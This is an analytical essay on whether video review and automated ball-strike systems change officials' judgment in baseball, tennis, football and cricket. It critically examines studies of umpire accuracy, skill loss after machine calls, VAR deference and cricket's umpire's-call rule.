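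The shift was no longer detectable at the start of the umpire's next game. Lee and colleagues examined 25,938 pitches called before that game's first reversal, and both estimates were close to zero (p = 0.996 and p = 0.670). The estimates are uncertain enough that a small lasting effect is possible, but they don't support the idea that umpires learn much from an individual correction.

Some of the shift within games may come from a distortion that could also affect the tennis results: the mistaken call itself makes the calls before the reversal look different from those after it. This comparison includes only about eight calls per game at each edge of the zone, so one mistake has a large effect. Comparing these games with upheld challenges probably doesn't remove all of the distortion.

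The distortion would appear only at the edge where the umpire made the mistake, and it would be gone by the next game. These two features make the result look like a brief, targeted adjustment. Umpires may well adjust after a public correction, as tennis officials seemed to, but the baseball evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.014 suggests.

### Calls against a team with no challenges left

In the seventh inning of an early-season game between Minnesota and Baltimore, Minnesota's Matt Wallner challenged a called third strike with the bases loaded. The pitch had crossed the middle of the plate at knee height, and the machine upheld the call. According to 404 Media, Minnesota could not challenge again for the rest of the game. Any later ball-strike mistake against Minnesota would therefore stand, while Baltimore could still challenge if it had a challenge left.

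Sometimes one team has run out of challenges and the other has not. These situations are the closest thing in baseball to a test of whether the threat of reversal matters, because both teams play under the same zone and the same umpire. When only the fielding team has challenges left, the machine can reverse a pitch wrongly called a ball but not one wrongly called a strike. If an umpire minds a reversal more than an uncorrected mistake, "strike" is then the safer call on a doubtful pitch. When the team without challenges is pitching, "ball" is the safer call.

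Some evidence suggests that umpires respond to such imbalances. Almog and colleagues cite *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 study by Michopoulos, Newberry and others, as evidence that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within games. A shift within games is easier to attribute to review than a change between seasons, since neither the new zone nor the new grading rule favours the team with more challenges left. But the imbalance is not random. A team usually runs out of challenges by contesting correct calls, and by then the game is often in its last innings, with different pitchers and stakes.

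Razzball, a fantasy-baseball site, has published the most direct figures on accuracy. For 91,034 pitches near the edge of the zone in 1,627 games in 2026, it recorded which team the call went against and how many challenges that team had left.

| Challenges left to the team the call went against | Wrong before review | Share of those mistakes that review reversed | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
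| Two | 17.3% | 25.0% | 13.0% |
| One | 17.2% | 21.8% | 13.4% |
| None | 18.1% | 0% | 17.8% |

A team without challenges suffered 37% more uncorrected mistakes than a team with two, but nearly all of the difference came from losing the ability to correct them. The share of initial calls that were wrong rose by only 0.8 percentage points, and even that may be too high. When a team has no challenges, the error rate should be the same before and after review, but Razzball reports 18.1% before and 17.8% after. If 17.8% is correct, the rise is 0.5 percentage points.

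Razzball treats the initial mistake rate as flat but does not test whether chance could explain the small rise. Its other figures allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. Teams ran out of challenges in about 27% of their games. If they typically had none left for the last two of nine innings, about 6% of the pitches, or some 5,500, fall in the bottom row of the table. With that many independent calls, the 0.8-point rise is about 1.5 times its standard error, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.8.

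These figures are evidence against a large effect on care in either direction. With no challenge available, umpires should have made noticeably fewer mistakes if they had been relying heavily on challenges to catch them, or noticeably more if the risk of exposure had been making them concentrate much harder. A small effect of either kind remains possible, particularly because Razzball did not adjust for the inning, the pitcher or the difficulty of the pitch. A team that has lost both challenges is also likely to be facing an umpire who is calling pitches accurately that day, which could hide some loss of care.

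A shift in threshold would be harder to see in these numbers. Razzball's figures for teams without challenges include games in which the opponent had also run out, when an umpire would have no reason to favour either call. Including those games would dilute any tendency to favour the team that could still challenge, so the nearly flat mistake rate is compatible with the shift that Michopoulos and colleagues found.

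A few unreviewed innings also can't show how umpires would call a season without challenges. An umpire who has called the machine's zone for seven innings has little reason to abandon it in the eighth, and the other team can usually still challenge.

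## Minor-league umpires who had machine calls and then lost them

Before the major leagues adopted challenges, more than a hundred umpires worked games in which a machine called every ball and strike and they only announced the result. Many of them later had to call pitches themselves again. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, found that they were about two percentage points less accurate than before they worked with the machine. Some of that drop probably reflects changes in how pitches were located and in the strike zone, but there are also signs that the umpires' skill declined.

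### Calls through an earpiece

Major League Baseball tries out new rules in the minor leagues, which have four levels, from Single-A up to Triple-A. A Single-A league in Florida began using machine calls in 2021. The Pacific Coast League, one of the two Triple-A leagues, followed in May 2022. In 2023, the machine called the first three games of each six-game series in both Triple-A leagues, and umpires called the last three.

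In machine games the plate umpire still ruled on plays at the plate, half-finished swings and pitches that bounced, according to Baseball-Reference's *Robot umpire*. Otherwise the umpire repeated the machine's call from an earpiece, but could overrule an obvious mistake. The Associated Press's *Robo umps reach Triple-A, but MLB rollout still uncertain* (2023) describes Brock Ballou announcing a third strike in the ninth inning to a batter who thought the pitch had missed the corner. The batter had no reason to argue with Ballou, who hadn't made the call. Umpires ejected players or coaches in about 5% of games before the trials, and Cho estimates that machine calls lowered this by 2.4 percentage points.

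Wang and colleagues report a 2024 league survey in which 54% of players and coaches preferred a challenge system, 38% preferred umpires alone and 8% preferred full automation. Triple-A dropped full automation that June, while South Korea's top league had just adopted it for every game.

### Two points below the starting level

Cho examined 62,678 major- and minor-league games from 2017 to 2023, with almost 8.9 million called pitches. The machine called 2,611 of these games. Leagues adopted it at different times and umpires moved between leagues, so Cho could follow the same umpires before, during and after their time with it. The model estimates the chance that a call was correct as

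δ₀ × machine now + δ₁ × machine earlier but not now + adjustments.

The analysis adjusts for the pitch's location, the count, the score, the players, the month, the umpire, and the ballpark in each year. δ₁ measures skill loss by comparing the change in an umpire's unaided accuracy with the change over the same period among umpires who never had the machine. The comparison is fair if accuracy in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, as it did before the machine arrived.

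Umpires' calls were 93.2% accurate before the machine and 6.4 percentage points more accurate with it. The gain reflects the machine's accuracy, since the umpires were relaying its calls. When they went back to calling pitches themselves, their accuracy was 2.0 points below the starting level (standard error 0.3). That is about three extra mistakes a game, roughly the gap between a median umpire and one at the 5th percentile. On harder pitches, from six inches outside the zone to 2.4 inches inside it, the drop was 3.7 points.

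Cho tracked umpires who had used machine calls in 2022 and then moved to a league without them. Their accuracy recovered slowly. An umpire works about 28 games behind the plate in a season, so the last row of the table covers the season's final weeks.

| Games behind the plate since the machine | Accuracy compared with before |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | −2.9 points |
| 6 to 10 | −2.7 |
| 11 to 15 | −2.9 |
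| 16 to 20 | −1.7 |
| 21 or more | −1.0 |

The weekly split in 2023 allowed a second test. Umpires take turns behind the plate, so whether an umpire's turn fell on a machine day was close to chance. For each game, Cho calculated the share of the umpire's games so far, including that one, that had used the machine. The share averaged 42%. Going from zero to 100% lowered accuracy by 2.0 points (standard error 0.7), but no umpire could make an unaided call at 100%, because the current game would count as one without the machine. At more typical shares of 36% to 50%, the estimated loss was 1.0 to 1.3 points.

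Even a short run of games with machine calls may have made umpires less accurate afterward. After one machine game, umpires were 0.2 points less accurate in their next unaided game, which could easily be chance. After two in a row they were 1.2 points less accurate, and after three in a row 1.0 points, though the last estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Umpires with more machine games in a row had also gone longer without calling a pitch themselves, about 8 days after one game, 16 after two and 24 after three.

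### How the pitches were located

Ballparks in the leagues that adopted the machine had tracking cameras. In many other minor-league parks, a scorer in the press box marked on a screen where each pitch seemed to cross the plate. The scorer could also see the umpire's call. A scorer who was unsure about a pitch might well mark it inside the zone if the umpire had called a strike and outside if he had called a ball, which would make the umpire look more accurate than he was.

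The averages suggest that scorers' records made umpires look more accurate than cameras' records did. Before the trials, minor-league umpires were right on about 95% of pitches in Cho's data, compared with about 91% for major-league umpires. It would be strange if the less experienced umpires were really that much better. An umpire who moved from a park with a scorer to one with cameras would therefore seem to get worse, even if he called every pitch as before.

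Cho's adjustment for each park in each year is meant to remove this problem, but it needs umpires in the same park who have not used the machine. Triple-A had few of them by 2023, when 64 of its 71 umpires worked with the machine at least once. Cho also repeated the analysis using only hand-plotted locations, which exist for every park, and the loss was still 1.5 points.

A breakdown of the main result gives more reason for doubt. The starting shares are for all umpires before 2021.

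| Share of all called pitches | Starting share | Change after the machine, in points |
|---|---|---|
| In the zone, called a strike | 28.1% | −1.0 |
| In the zone, called a ball | 0.8% | −0.5 |
| Outside the zone, called a ball | 65.1% | −1.0 |
| Outside the zone, called a strike | 5.9% | +2.5 |

Together, the first two rows show that the share of pitches in the zone fell by 1.5 points. An umpire's call can't change where a pitch went, so pitchers must have thrown differently or the recorded locations must have shifted. Suppose the cameras now placed 1.5% of pitches just outside the zone instead of inside it, and umpires called those pitches strikes as before. That alone would lower measured accuracy by 1.5 points. The remaining 0.5-point fall would come from a 1.0-point rise in mistaken strikes, partly offset by a 0.5-point fall in mistaken balls, as expected if umpires' threshold had moved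 towards calling strikes.

That is the extreme case, and the true split is unknown. The hand-plotted check doesn't settle it, because the share of pitches in the zone falls by 2.2 points there, more than the entire loss of accuracy. Cho converted clicks into feet by locating the zone in each park from the area where umpires called strikes more than 95% of the time, so those accuracy figures depend partly on the calls being assessed.

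The 2023 rotation is less precise, but it is much better evidence because it uses only camera locations and compares umpires working in the same leagues in the same season. A change of cameras also can't easily explain the slow recovery in the earlier table, since it should lower accuracy by about the same amount in April and September.

### Did the best umpires lose most?

Cho reports that skilled umpires lost the most accuracy. Among umpires who had worked in Triple-A or the majors, the top quarter by 2021 accuracy lost 4.7 points, while the bottom quarter lost 0.9, a drop that was not statistically significant. The gap between the two groups shrank from 6.0 points to 2.1. Umpires with less experience and those who had never worked in the majors also lost more. Cho suggests that umpires with major-league experience may have tried harder to keep their skills because they expected promotion.

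| Group | Accuracy before | Change after the machine, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter by accuracy | 96.1% | −4.7 |
| Middle half | 94.8% | −4.6 |
| Bottom quarter | 90.1% | −0.9 |
| Up to 6 years' experience | 95.3% | −5.3 |
| Over 6 and up to 9 years | 94.8% | −4.2 |
| More than 9 years | 89.5% | −1.8 |
| No major-league experience | 95.3% | −4.9 |
| Some major-league experience | 89.7% | −1.5 |

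Every group that started near 95% lost more than four points, and every group that started near 90% lost less than two. Those starting levels are also close to the averages for minor-league and major-league data, respectively. The "skilled" umpires may therefore have been mainly those whose earlier pitches a scorer had plotted, in which case their recorded accuracy had the furthest to fall when they moved to parks with cameras. An umpire who had already worked in the majors would have had many calls measured by camera before the trials began. These figures don't establish that good umpires have more skill to lose, though the idea is reasonable.

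Differences between umpires who change leagues and those who stay are a smaller concern, because comparing each umpire with his own past removes any fixed difference in ability. Cho also compared umpires who had used the machine only with others who had changed leagues, which gave a loss of 2.5 points, and then only with others who had been promoted, which gave a loss of 2.7. Pitchers had adapted to the machine by throwing to different parts of the zone, but reweighting the data to allow for this still gave a loss of 2.4 points.

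### Umpires may have learned another zone

The machine did not always use the zone that Cho used to grade umpires. Wang and colleagues list the machine's zone as 19 inches wide from 2020 and 17 inches wide from 2023, with a top that moved between 51% and 56% of the batter's height. An umpire who spent 2022 announcing strikes an inch off either side of the plate might have kept calling them in 2023. Cho's data would count those calls as mistaken strikes, the kind of mistake that increased, and the umpire would seem to have lost skill.

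Cho tested whether umpires had simply adopted the machine's altered zone by grading the same calls against it. The loss in accuracy fell from 2.0 points to 0.9. Because some loss remained, Cho concludes that umpires had not simply adopted that zone. That seems right, but grading against the altered zone also removed more than half of the loss. The 0.9 is a rough figure, because Cho describes the altered zone as two inches wider on each side, while Baseball America's *MLB Outlines 2023 Minor League Rules Changes* and Wang and colleagues both imply one inch.

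This explanation fits the 2023 rotation less well. By then the machine's zone was as wide as the plate, and its top was at 51% of the batter's height, which seems to have been lower than the top of Cho's zone. Measured by Cho's zone, the machine wrongly called more pitches balls than umpires did. If umpires had copied the machine, those with more exposure to it should have called fewer strikes, but they called slightly more.

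The mismatch between zones also helps to explain why raw accuracy across the whole dataset was 93.0% both with and without the machine. Cho puts the tracking error of the current cameras at under a tenth of an inch, so the machine can't have been wrong on 7% of pitches. Many of its apparent mistakes must have been pitches where its zone differed from Cho's. The unaided calls also included many that scorers had plotted generously, and pitchers threw a smaller share of pitches into the zone in machine games. In Triple-A in 2023, where cameras tracked every pitch, raw accuracy was 94.0% with the machine and 90.1% without it. The machine clearly helped, but the 6.4-point estimate depends heavily on the adjustments.

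### Was it lack of practice?

If umpires did lose skill, the obvious explanation is lack of practice. An umpire who works 28 games behind the plate in a season, at about 150 calls a game, makes 4,200 ball-strike decisions. Under full automation, the machine makes them instead.

Cho compared this with the effect of the 2020 pandemic, which cancelled the minor-league season but only shortened the major-league one. In the first month of the 2021 season, minor-league umpires' accuracy had fallen by 0.8 points relative to that of major-league umpires, a drop on the edge of statistical significance. Over the whole season the drop was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Cho therefore argues that disuse alone can't explain the 2.0-point loss after machine calls. Cho suggests that umpires who expect a machine to take over the job may stop practising or lose confidence in their own judgment.

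The comparison is not straightforward. Umpires who sat out 2020 mostly returned to the same kind of parks and the same zone, so neither problem with the main estimate would have added to their loss. Only 84 of the 167 umpires in the comparison returned, although those who did and those who didn't had been about equally accurate beforehand. The loss of 1.0 to 1.3 points in the 2023 rotation is closer to the 0.8 points, and the difference is well within the uncertainty. However, umpires in that rotation were still calling more than half of their own games. If disuse alone explained the loss, they should have lost less than umpires who had called nothing for a year.

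Cho also looked for a loss in a different task, judging whether the runner or the ball reached first base first. Teams can ask officials to review these calls on video. In major-league games in 2023, umpires who had used the machine the year before had 0.09 more first-base calls reversed per game than other umpires, who averaged about 0.14. Cho takes this as a sign that the loss had spread to a related skill.

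More likely, these umpires were weaker at first base to begin with. They were younger and less experienced than the comparison umpires, and Cho had no record of their first-base calls from before the machine. Adjusting for years of experience may not make a minor-league umpire on call-up comparable with an established major-league one. The machine had also never made first-base calls, so the minor-league umpires had kept practising that skill throughout 2022.

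Research on AI assistance gives some support to the practice explanation. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some software developers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with the assistant understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. But they were learning something new, whereas the umpires had years of practice before they had machine calls.

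### The weekend games had challenges

In Triple-A in 2023, umpires called the Friday-to-Sunday games themselves, but teams could challenge their calls, which affects what Cho's study can show about review. The main text describes these games only as called "without assistance", but an appendix adds that they used the challenge system. This matches the league's plans, which Baseball America reported before the season. Each team would have three challenges in those games and would keep any that succeeded. That July, the Associated Press (2023) also described half the games as machine-called and the other half as open to challenge.

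The same schedule continued into 2024. *Triple-A team slams the door* (2024) describes a Friday game that April in which the umpire called a ball with two outs in the ninth inning and Gwinnett leading by a run. Gwinnett's catcher challenged, and the machine changed the call to a strike, ending the game. The umpire had made the original call without help, knowing the machine could reverse it.

The data contain only the final call, so Cho would have counted that pitch as a correct strike. Teams made about 4.4 challenges per game and a third succeeded, which means the machine corrected about 0.9% of calls. Without those corrections, the umpires' accuracy in 2023 would have been about 89.2% instead of 90.1%. Corrections may have been more common, because the league put the success rate at 47% the following year, according to the Associated Press article *MLB switching to challenge system full-time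 for robot umpires experiment at Triple-A*.

Cho points out that these corrections hide some of the loss by making umpires look more accurate after their time with the machine. But the prospect of review could also have changed the initial calls. In the main analysis, Cho compared some umpires who had used the machine and now worked under challenges with umpires in leagues that had no challenges. If umpires became less accurate because they relied on challenges to catch their mistakes, that drop would be counted as skill loss. The 2023 rotation largely avoids this problem because all of its unaided calls were open to challenge, regardless of how much the umpire had used the machine.

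### Hearing the answer first

An umpire who hears the machine's call through an earpiece doesn't need to judge the pitch himself. He could do so anyway and compare his call with the machine's, which would be excellent practice, but the job doesn't require it. Under a challenge system, he still makes all 4,200 decisions himself.

Hearing the machine's call first also limits what an umpire can learn from it. Major-league umpires had received feedback on every pitch since 2009, and their accuracy rose for years. The Triple-A umpires heard the machine's call on every pitch before they said anything, so they might never find out which pitches they would have missed.

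A study of chess learners described in INSEAD Knowledge suggests that how people get help affects how much they learn. Students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less than half as much as students whose help the system rationed. Those with unlimited access knew they were relying on it too much but still used it more and more. Umpires with an earpiece had even less control over the help they got, since they heard the call on every pitch whether they wanted it or not.

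Cho's results are therefore a poor guide to how review affects skill. Umpires under review still practice making calls, so any loss of skill would have to come from taking less care over them. Lee and colleagues found no sign of this in the majors in 2026. But one season is a short time for skill to fade, and those umpires have not yet had to work without review again.

The minor leagues may offer a better test. According to *Triple-A to employ challenge system over full ABS for rest of season* (2024), every Triple-A game used challenges from 25 June 2024. Umpires who had been calling pitches in half their games now called them in every game, subject to the same challenges as before. If machine calls had been eroding their skill, their initial calls should have become more accurate over the following months, with the largest gains among those who had worked the largest share of machine-called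 games.

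## Football and cricket, where review favours the first decision

In tennis and baseball challenges, the machine's answer replaces the official's whenever the two differ. Football and cricket give more weight to the official's first decision. A football referee's call stands unless a colleague watching replays finds a clear and obvious error. A cricket umpire's call stands when ball tracking predicts only a glancing hit on the stumps. Both sports deliberately leave some probable mistakes in place. Final decisions have become more accurate, but there is little good evidence on whether officials' initial calls have changed.

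### The clear-and-obvious standard

The video assistant referee, or VAR, watches replays away from the pitch and talks to the referee by headset. The top German and Italian leagues adopted the system in 2017, and the English Premier League followed in 2019. The VAR checks goals, penalties, mistaken identity and straight red cards, which a referee shows for a single serious offence. The VAR normally tells the referee the answer to a question of fact, such as whether a foul happened inside the penalty area. If the question is one of judgment, the VAR can recommend that the referee look again on a pitchside monitor, and the referee makes the final decision.

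Two tackles that the Premier League explained during the 2024–25 season show how the VAR applies the standard. A referee sent off West Ham's Guido Rodríguez for forceful contact with an opponent's shin. Replays showed slight contact with the boot, so the referee had the facts wrong, and he reduced the card to a yellow after going to the monitor. In the other case, the referee showed Fulham's Tom Cairney a yellow card for catching an opponent high on the calf. The VAR judged the tackle forceful enough for a red card, and the referee agreed after watching it again. Much of that decision was a judgment about how much force deserves a red card.

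### How much review corrects

Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues (2021), in *Video assistant referees (VAR)*, examined 2,195 matches in 13 countries from the system's first two seasons. VARs made 9,732 checks, of which 795 led to a review. Half of the checks took 22 seconds or less. Referees went to the monitor in 534 of the reviews, which typically took about a minute. Initial calls were right 92.1% of the time and final calls 98.3%, so review removed nearly four-fifths of the mistakes. *Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event* cites an analysis of 804 trial matches in which accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 93% to 98.9%.

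Both percentages in the larger study come from matches with VAR, so they measure what review corrected, not whether referees' initial calls became better or worse once a VAR was watching. Spitz and colleagues also left out incidents on which their expert referees disagreed. A clear-and-obvious standard is most likely to preserve the initial call in those incidents, so the 98.3% is weak evidence about the cases where the standard matters most.

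The Premier League has a five-member panel that votes on disputed incidents. Three members are former players or coaches, one represents the league and one represents the referees' organisation. The panel votes first on whether the on-field call was right, then on whether the VAR was right to intervene or stay out. The league kept the full judgments private until August 2026, when it began publishing them weekly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Premier League to share independent body's review of referee, VAR decisions*.

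The Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Match Round 2 decisions* (2026) covers 25 incidents that a VAR could have reviewed. A panel thought the initial call was wrong in five of them. Review corrected two, an offside goal and a foul just outside the penalty area, both questions of fact. The VAR missed one clear error, a penalty that Arsenal should have had in the last minutes at Aston Villa. The panel agreed that the other two mistakes should stand because they were not clear and obvious. In one of these, four of the five panel members thought Brentford should have had a penalty against Leeds, but three still thought the VAR was right not to intervene.

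BBC Sport's *Every VAR Error* (2026) gives the panel's totals for the 2025–26 season. The panel found 20 missed interventions, three wrong interventions and two cases in which a referee at the monitor wrongly rejected the VAR's advice. It found another 29 mistaken calls that were not bad enough for the VAR to correct. More mistakes therefore stood because they fell below the standard for intervention than because VARs failed to apply it.

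Of the 49 mistaken calls that stood because the VAR missed them or the standard prevented a correction, 39 were penalties or red cards that the referee should have given. Four were penalties that the referee should not have given, and the other six concerned goals. This doesn't prove that referees are too reluctant to punish, because they turn down far more penalty appeals than they accept. In the second round of 2026–27, for example, the panel considered 14 penalties not given and three given.

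The season's 25 VAR errors were up from 18 the year before, but below the 31 in 2023–24 and 38 in 2022–23. The rise could easily be chance. It also depends on close votes, since one panel member changing sides would have reclassified eight of the 20 missed interventions. There have been more errors in the current season. Babalola (2026), in *EPL*, reports that the panel thought Liverpool should have had a penalty against Arsenal after a defender pulled back Alexander Isak.

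### Did referees change their initial calls?

*Monitoring experts* (Holder, Ehrmann and König, 2021) compares the two seasons before VAR was introduced with the two after in the top German and Italian leagues. Without VAR intervention, referees gave more than 25% fewer penalties and more than 30% fewer red cards than before. The totals stayed about the same because VAR interventions made up the difference. Holder and colleagues suggest that referees were unsure of some calls and preferred to benefit from the new system rather than be corrected by it.

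That would be deference, but the same numbers could appear without any change in referees' behaviour. Suppose that before VAR, referees gave 100 penalties a season, of which 25 were wrong, and missed another 25 that they should have given. If they carry on as before and VAR corrects every mistake, it cancels the 25 wrong penalties and adds the 25 missing ones. The season still has 100 penalties, but only 75 came directly from referees. To find out whether referees had become more hesitant, one would have to add back the penalties that VAR cancelled, which a season's record normally leaves out.

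Johansen, Byrkjedal and colleagues (2026), in *When technology meets judgment*, compared the Premier League with the Championship, England's second division, which had no VAR in either of the seasons they studied. Most football studies lack such a comparison group. Between 2018–19 and 2023–24, penalties in the Premier League rose by 0.07 per match relative to the Championship, red cards by 0.07 and yellow cards by 0.37.

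Nearly all of the difference in penalties comes from the Championship, which did not have VAR and where penalties fell from 0.24 per match to 0.18. In the Premier League, they rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The published standard error of 0.0068 also seems much too small. If penalties occurred independently, ordinary variation between matches would give a standard error of about 0.047, and the estimated effect would be only 1.5 times that. The figures count final decisions, so even a reliable increase could come from VARs adding penalties that referees had missed.

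Yellow cards should be more useful, because during those seasons VARs could not review a decision to show one, while the referee knew that other calls were open to review. But the two leagues were following different trends before VAR. Between 2016–17 and 2017–18, yellow cards fell by 0.60 per match in the Premier League and by 0.04 in the Championship. That gap of 0.56 arose without VAR, so it is hard to attribute a later difference of 0.37 to VAR, and Johansen and colleagues treat the later result as exploratory.

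To isolate the effect of being watched, *Compared to without video assistant referee* compares Chinese Super League matches in which a VAR was present but never intervened with matches that had no VAR. But in matches without an intervention, the referee usually made no clear mistake, so matches in the first group will tend to be better refereed and easier to referee even if being watched has no effect.

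Changes to the rules make before-and-after comparisons harder still. Lawmakers and leagues changed the definition and interpretation of handball, a common reason for a penalty, in the years when VAR was spreading. A count of penalties before and after VAR can't separate the effect of VAR from the effect of those changes. The same problem will affect studies of the current season. IFAB's *Changes to the Laws of the Game 2026/27*, from the body that writes football's laws, lets VARs review red cards that result from a clearly incorrect second yellow and lets competitions allow reviews of corner kicks. The Premier League (2026) has told its officials that VARs may also look at some attacking fouls that begin before a corner or free kick.

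The panel's figures measure initial calls more directly, though they cover only recent seasons. After 20 rounds of 2024–25, the Premier League reported that 87% of on-field calls were correct before VAR, compared with 84% at the same stage a year earlier. After 25 rounds the figures were 86% and 85%. The league had introduced the phrase "referee's call" that season to stress that the initial decision should normally stand, so comparing the two seasons is a rough test of whether a stronger presumption in favour of that decision improves initial calls. By round 23 the panel had counted 64 incorrect calls, down from 80 a year earlier, which implies roughly 500 incidents in each season. With samples that size, chance alone could easily move the percentage by two points.

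### Favouring the home team

Referees' treatment of home teams could reveal a change in judgment even when the correct call is unknown. Holder and colleagues found that, before VAR, referees in Italy added about 8.6 seconds less at the end of a close match for each goal in the home team's favour. With VAR the figure was 1.4 seconds. They conclude that the bias had disappeared, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because the two estimates have standard errors of 4.7 and 9.3 seconds. They found no such bias in Germany in either period.

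VAR does not check how much added time the referee allows. A later study by Kocsoy covered six European leagues from 2018 to 2023, when most of them were already using VAR. *Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026) reports that matches in that study ended 44 seconds sooner when the home team led by one goal than when the away team did. If that difference reflects favouritism, VAR had not removed it from unreviewed decisions.

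Holder and colleagues found that VARs intervened on penalties about equally often for home and away teams. They infer that home teams get more penalties because they attack more, not because referees favour them. But interventions would also be equal if referees favoured home teams only in doubtful cases, because those rarely meet the clear-and-obvious standard for intervening. For red cards, VARs intervened disproportionately against home teams in the first season, but the number of interventions then fell from 31 to nine and the pattern did not continue.

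In *Effects of the Video Assistant Referee on Games in the Bundesliga*, Böttger and Vischer (2024) examined 1,880 reviewed situations in the top two German divisions and found that VAR counteracted referees' bias only to a limited extent. A presumption in favour of the initial call would produce that result if the bias was mostly in borderline decisions. Another possible explanation is that the person reviewing the replay shares some of the referee's biases.

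### At the monitor

When the VAR recommends a second look, the referee nearly always changes the call. Walker and colleagues counted 250 visits to the monitor in the Premier League between 2021 and 2025. In five, the referee had not seen the incident and so had no call to change. In the other 245, the referee changed the call 233 times, or 95%, and kept it 12 times.

This looks like deference, but a referee who gave the VAR's opinion no weight at all might do the same. VARs recommend a review only when they think the referee has clearly gone wrong. The 66 correct interventions out of 70 that the Premier League counted for part of 2024–25 come to 94%. A referee who ignored the recommendation and judged every replay perfectly would therefore have changed about 94% of the calls. (The 70 interventions included some factual ones that needed no visit to the monitor, so the comparison is rough.)

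The cases in which the VAR was wrong are the informative ones, and BBC Sport's list for 2025–26 has three. In each, the referee changed the initial call after the review, although the panel thought that call was right, unanimously in two of the cases. As a result, two goals were disallowed and Chelsea received a penalty. No referee on the list went to the monitor and rejected advice that the panel considered wrong. The list has two cases in which referees rejected the VAR's advice, and in both the panel thought they should have taken it.

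Five incidents are far too few to measure how readily referees defer to the VAR. They do show that a visit to the monitor is not a reliable second check, since referees at the monitor that season rejected none of the VARs' bad advice and some of the good. The referee has about a minute, in front of the crowd, and watches replays that the VAR has selected. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* points out that slow motion can also change how deliberate or violent a tackle looks. So even a referee who judges the replay independently may be led to the VAR's conclusion by how it was shown.

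Who gives the advice also seems to matter. Walker and colleagues describe research on the top Dutch league from 2019 to 2021, in which younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs recommended more interventions and referees were more likely to reject their recommendations. Referees may have found it easier to contradict a junior colleague. But VARs who recommend more interventions probably also flag more doubtful cases, and referees would be right to reject more of those.

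Walker and colleagues also noticed that English referees kept 12 calls, nine of which concerned the home team. They suggest that the nearby home crowd influenced referees, and propose moving the monitor into the tunnel. The pattern is weak evidence of crowd influence, because about 60% of all the calls reviewed at the monitor concerned the home team. At that rate, nine or more out of 12 would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The category also includes red cards for home players, so a call that concerned the home team did not necessarily favour it.

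A league could test whether referees are deferring to the VAR or responding to better evidence by showing the same replays to other qualified referees without telling them the initial call or the VAR's recommendation. If this second group reached the VAR's conclusion much less often than the referees at the monitor did, the recommendation must be influencing the result.

### The delayed flag

An assistant referee raises a flag when an attacker is offside, meaning too far forward when a teammate plays the ball. Before VAR, the flag normally went up at once and the attack ended. Under the VAR protocol, an assistant who sees a close offside during a promising attack should keep the flag down until the attack is over. If the attack leads to a goal, the assistant raises the flag and the VAR checks the decision.

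Assistants delay the flag so that a wrong call does not stop play, which review cannot restart. Mistaken "out" calls caused the same problem in tennis. An assistant who raises the flag a few seconds late has made the same judgment as before and is following an instruction about when to announce it, though to spectators the delay looks like deference.

Deference would begin if assistants left the flag down even after the goal because they expected the VAR to find any offside. Researchers could detect this by comparing assistants' final signals with players' tracked positions before and after VAR was introduced. *How does Video Assistant Referee (VAR) modify the game in elite soccer?* compared 1,024 German and Italian matches from the seasons before and after VAR and found fewer offsides with VAR, but this is only a hint of deference. Assistants may have flagged fewer close cases, or forwards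 may have timed their runs more carefully because they knew cameras would catch them offside. Böttger and Vischer also cite research from 2012 showing that assistants missed offsides more often than they wrongly signalled them, so assistants were already somewhat inclined to let play continue before VAR.

Offside is a question of fact, so the VAR does not apply the clear-and-obvious standard to it. The Premier League draws thick lines on the replay and counts the attacker as onside if the margin falls within them. This tolerance confirmed a Newcastle goal at Tottenham in the second round of 2026–27. It favours the attacker whichever way the assistant referee called it, whereas cricket's margin favours the umpire's original decision.

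### One ball, two results

In cricket, a bowler tries to hit three upright wooden stumps behind the batter. If the ball hits the batter's leg first, the fielding side can appeal for leg before wicket, or lbw. The umpire has to judge where the ball bounced, where it struck the batter, whether it touched the bat, and whether it would have hit the stumps. An out decision ends the batter's innings.

International cricket introduced the Decision Review System in 2009. The batter can challenge an "out" and the fielding captain a "not out", and each side has a limited number of failed challenges. A third umpire then reviews the decision using replays and ball tracking. The tracking system measures the ball's path up to the batter's leg and, unlike the tennis system, estimates where it would have gone next.

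Suppose every condition for lbw is clearly met except whether the ball would have hit the stumps. The result then depends on how much of the ball's width, about 72 mm, overlaps the stumps in the projection.

| Projected overlap | If the umpire said "out" | If the umpire said "not out" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reversed: not out | Stands: not out |
| 29 mm, less than half the ball | Stands: out | Stands: not out |
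| 43 mm, more than half the ball | Stands: out | Reversed: out |

The middle row is "umpire's call", where the same projected path can end one batter's innings and let another continue, depending on the umpire's original decision. A side whose challenge fails this way keeps it for later use. Virat Kohli, then India's captain, complained that the rule was "creating a lot of confusion" and suggested giving the batter out if any part of the ball would have hit. According to *Umpire's call upheld as ICC makes DRS tweaks*, the International Cricket Council (ICC), which runs the international game, kept the rule but extended the target upwards to the top of the bails, the small crosspieces on the stumps.

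The margin is only loosely related to the projection's uncertainty, which is the usual justification for it. Suppose the projection's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 mm. A ball with a projected overlap of 29 mm would have missed the stumps less than 3% of the time, while one with a 5 mm overlap would have missed 37% of the time. Under the rule, both are too close to overrule the umpire. Yet if the projection shows the ball missing by 5 mm, review reverses an "out" call, despite a 37% chance that the ball would have hit.

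The presumption is therefore less even-handed than it looks. The laws require only that the ball would have hit the stumps, however slightly. If the projection is accurate, an umpire who says "not out" to a ball that would have clipped them is wrong, but review lets the decision stand. Review doesn't protect the opposite mistake, where the umpire says "out" to a ball that would have missed.

### How cautious are cricket umpires?

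Umpires traditionally give the batter the benefit of the doubt. Adie, Renshaw and colleagues (2020), in *When in doubt, it's not out*, tested this with 5,578 lbw decisions in elite Australian matches between 2009 and 2016. Umpires distinguished "out" from "not out" very well but leaned towards "not out" in every format. QUT (2020), the university where Joshua Adie did the research, reported that 98.08% of the decisions were correct.

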